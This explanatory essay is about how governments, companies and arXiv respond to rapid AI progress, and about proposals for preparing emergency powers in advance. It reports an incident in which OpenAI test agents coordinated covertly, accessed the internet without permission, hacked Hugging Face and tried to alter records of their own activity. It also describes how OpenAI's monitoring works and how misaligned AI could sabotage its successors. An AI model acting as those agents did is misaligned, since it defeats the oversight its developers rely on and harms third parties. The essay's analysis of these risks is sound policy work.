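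The US government acted within days of Anthropic releasing Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the company received an export-control order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted.

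arXiv also acted alone, but with less effect. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. In October they rose by another 4%, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers in a month, and submissions might have risen even more without it, so one month of data can't show whether it works.

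Britain chose a slower route. On 30 November, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will seek an agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. This order makes some sense, since a British law would have limited power over companies that train their models abroad. But an agreement in 2027 would still need national laws to enforce it.

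The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at today's pace, to make the progress AI would make during each response if it advanced ten times as fast.

| Response | Time taken | Progress with a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops a job after deciding to | Up to 35 seconds | Up to 6 minutes |
| OpenAI notices a problem and stops the run by hand, 20 September | Almost 3 hours | About 28 hours |
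| US government restricts Fable 5 after its release, 9–12 June | 3 days | 1 month |
| OpenAI pauses training, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Almost 4 months, at companies that keep training |
| US government lifts its restrictions, 12–30 June | 18 days | 6 months |
| Britain seeks international principles, 30 November 2026 to the end of 2027 | Up to 13 months | Up to 11 years |

### What the fast responses had in common

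In each of the fast cases, one organisation could act without waiting for rivals, voters or other countries to agree, and it controlled something the AI depended on. OpenAI runs the computers its models use, and the US government could put pressure on a single American company. Both stopped something, which is quicker and easier to reverse than building something new.

arXiv had similar control over its own website, yet submissions kept rising. A quick decision may achieve little if its effect depends on the behaviour of thousands of people.

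The government's speed also had drawbacks. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the June order apparently followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The government had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, it is also doubtful that export law covered the case. In May 2025, the Trump administration had rescinded a rule that would have put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the list of controlled items.

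A more predictable system would take longer to set up. According to an article in Just Security, mandatory licensing of AI models would need authorization from an existing law or a new one from Congress, and the courts would quickly block any attempt without it. In early August, the administration instead reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for reviewing advanced models but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell what would trigger the next order. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

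Stopping an AI gives people time, but they have to use that time well. OpenAI spent its two-week pause in August strengthening its research environments and monitoring more of its training. If rivals were advancing at ten times today's pace, a pause of that length would put a company behind them by what now takes 20 weeks. A company acting alone would therefore find pauses harder to justify just as they became more useful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed coordinating a pause with rival companies, but Siddiqui notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that agreement may be difficult.

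Governments have the same problem. Condon reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers. Trump also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there.

### When threats speed up more than defences

A slow response does less harm if AI speeds up defences as much as threats. Chan and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, argued in September 2026 that whether it does depends on the field. In cybersecurity, AI can help attackers find flaws and help defenders fix them, so both sides could work as fast as the AI does. Even there, an organisation may take weeks to install a fix that an AI wrote in minutes.

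Attack and defense are less evenly matched in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. If AI cut vaccine design from two months to a day, and production and delivery still took ten months, people would get the vaccine only about 16% sooner. Models that can help make biological weapons might also appear before developers have adequate safeguards against misuse.

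Chan and colleagues worry more broadly that an intelligence explosion would make many such dangers arrive sooner, including attacks, job losses and loss of control over AI, and leave society less time to adapt to or avoid them. They also describe two ways automated research could weaken the people and institutions that are supposed to respond.

One risk is a loss of oversight inside AI companies. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned AI, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, could then sabotage the training of its successors. Chan and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that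 hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with records of their own activity. The incident is strong evidence that agents can get past the limits their developers set, but much weaker evidence that they would try to keep power over people, which would require broader and more lasting aims.

The other is the erosion of checks on power. Courts, rival companies and other countries can restrain an actor only if it can't vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre them. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. A small group with secret access to the best AI could use it to manipulate decision-makers. Over time, governments that automate their work would need the cooperation of fewer people, so an official who refused an unlawful order would be less of an obstacle.

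### Preparing the response in advance

Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare their responses before an explosion begins and activate them as evidence arrives. They want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does and how quickly their systems are improving. Companies use their newest AI internally first, so outsiders might otherwise miss the start of an explosion. They also want governments to consider limits on how fast capabilities may increase, ways to pause particular jobs in data centres, and emergency plans for several kinds of crisis.

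Institutions could respond faster to rapid AI progress if they prepared early. Suppose a law takes two years to pass and lets a regulator halt a training run within three days if the AI fails an agreed test. If legislators pass it before progress speeds up, only two years of progress occur in the meantime. Once progress is ten times as fast, the regulator's three-day response would span about a month of progress at the earlier rate, whereas passing a new law would span twenty years of it. However, it is difficult to choose a test in advance that will still detect the right danger.

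AI companies might not oppose such a law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements based on what AI systems can do, and that it would support state laws until then. The details could still be contentious, since a company may favour rules that suit its own practices.

Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed emergency powers to slow every company except one it favours. The June order shows why this is a realistic concern. Transformer observed that the government's relationship with Anthropic was already so poor that outsiders couldn't easily tell whether officials were acting for safety or trying to crush a company they disliked. Published thresholds and independent tests would make such abuse easier to detect.

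Some agreements may also be possible only in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an agreement to share power after AI matches human experts, which countries have more reason to sign while nobody knows who will be ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people can't leave every problem to a future superintelligence, because some problems will arrive before it does.

### What could help institutions keep up

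AI can speed up oversight as well as research. OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. No human team could read that much output. The detectors pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any visible reasoning. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It also expects AI to do most security work soon. But Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably for oversight, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

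Governments could use AI too, but much of their delay comes from the need for people to agree. Suppose a law takes two years to make, half of it spent on research and drafting. If AI did that work instantly, the law would still take a year. If technology were advancing ten times faster than it does today, legislators would then fall behind by ten years of progress at today's pace, instead of twenty.

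Physical delays also give institutions some time to respond, though very little against cyberattacks. Chan and colleagues add that AI may become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give institutions time to deal with one problem before facing the rest.

Forecasters disagree about how much this would matter. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot survey in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chances of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The typical expert gave each event a chance of more than 18%, while the typical superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. When asked to assume that AI progress became three or even ten times as fast, both groups raised their estimates, but the gap remained. The superforecasters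 expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

Eighteen people are too few to show who is right, and they answered before the events of 2026. But the survey shows that people can all assume a fast takeoff and still disagree greatly about its consequences.

### Falling behind, losing to a rival and losing control

A fast takeoff does not by itself establish that human institutions will fall behind, that one actor will gain a decisive advantage, or that humans will lose control. These are separate claims, though writers on AI risk often infer the second or third from the first.

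Institutions can fall behind even in a slow takeoff. If METR's time horizon for AI tasks kept doubling at its rate since 2023, it would grow almost 50-fold during a two-year law-making process. If AI could do one-hour tasks when the process began, it could do tasks lasting more than a working week by the end. Institutions could also keep up with parts of a fast takeoff. A company that can detect a dangerous training run and stop it in minutes might control that danger even if progress were ten times as fast.

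One actor can gain a decisive advantage only if its rivals can't catch up in time. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that models anyone can download were about four months behind the best closed ones. If progress became ten times as fast and the gap stayed at four months, the leader would be ahead by more than three years of progress at today's pace. If copying, leaks and published research also sped up and the gap shrank to 12 days, the leader would be no further ahead than before. The gap could be larger than it looks, because companies may keep their best models private.

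Whoever has a large lead in software must also turn it into power that others can't resist. A country three years ahead in AI might still depend on foreign chip factories or face a rival with nuclear weapons. It would have to overcome those obstacles before its rivals caught up or acted against it.

Whether people lose control of AI depends on what AI systems aim to do and whether people can correct them. If AI reliably did what its developers intended, even a very fast takeoff would leave people in charge, though perhaps only a few of them. If AI had harmful aims and hid them well, people could lose control slowly, by handing over more and more work to systems they wrongly trusted.

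Speed still makes loss of control more likely. Suppose developers need six months to test whether a new model is safe to use for research. If a new model arrives every year, they can finish testing it before the next one arrives. If one arrives every month, they must either use models they don't yet understand or hold back each one for five months after its successor is ready.

Close competition makes it harder for any company or country to dominate, but it also gives each of them a reason to skip those six months of testing. A developer with a long lead could wait without being overtaken, and if it did, people would have a better chance of keeping control of AI, though they would have to trust that developer not to abuse its lead.
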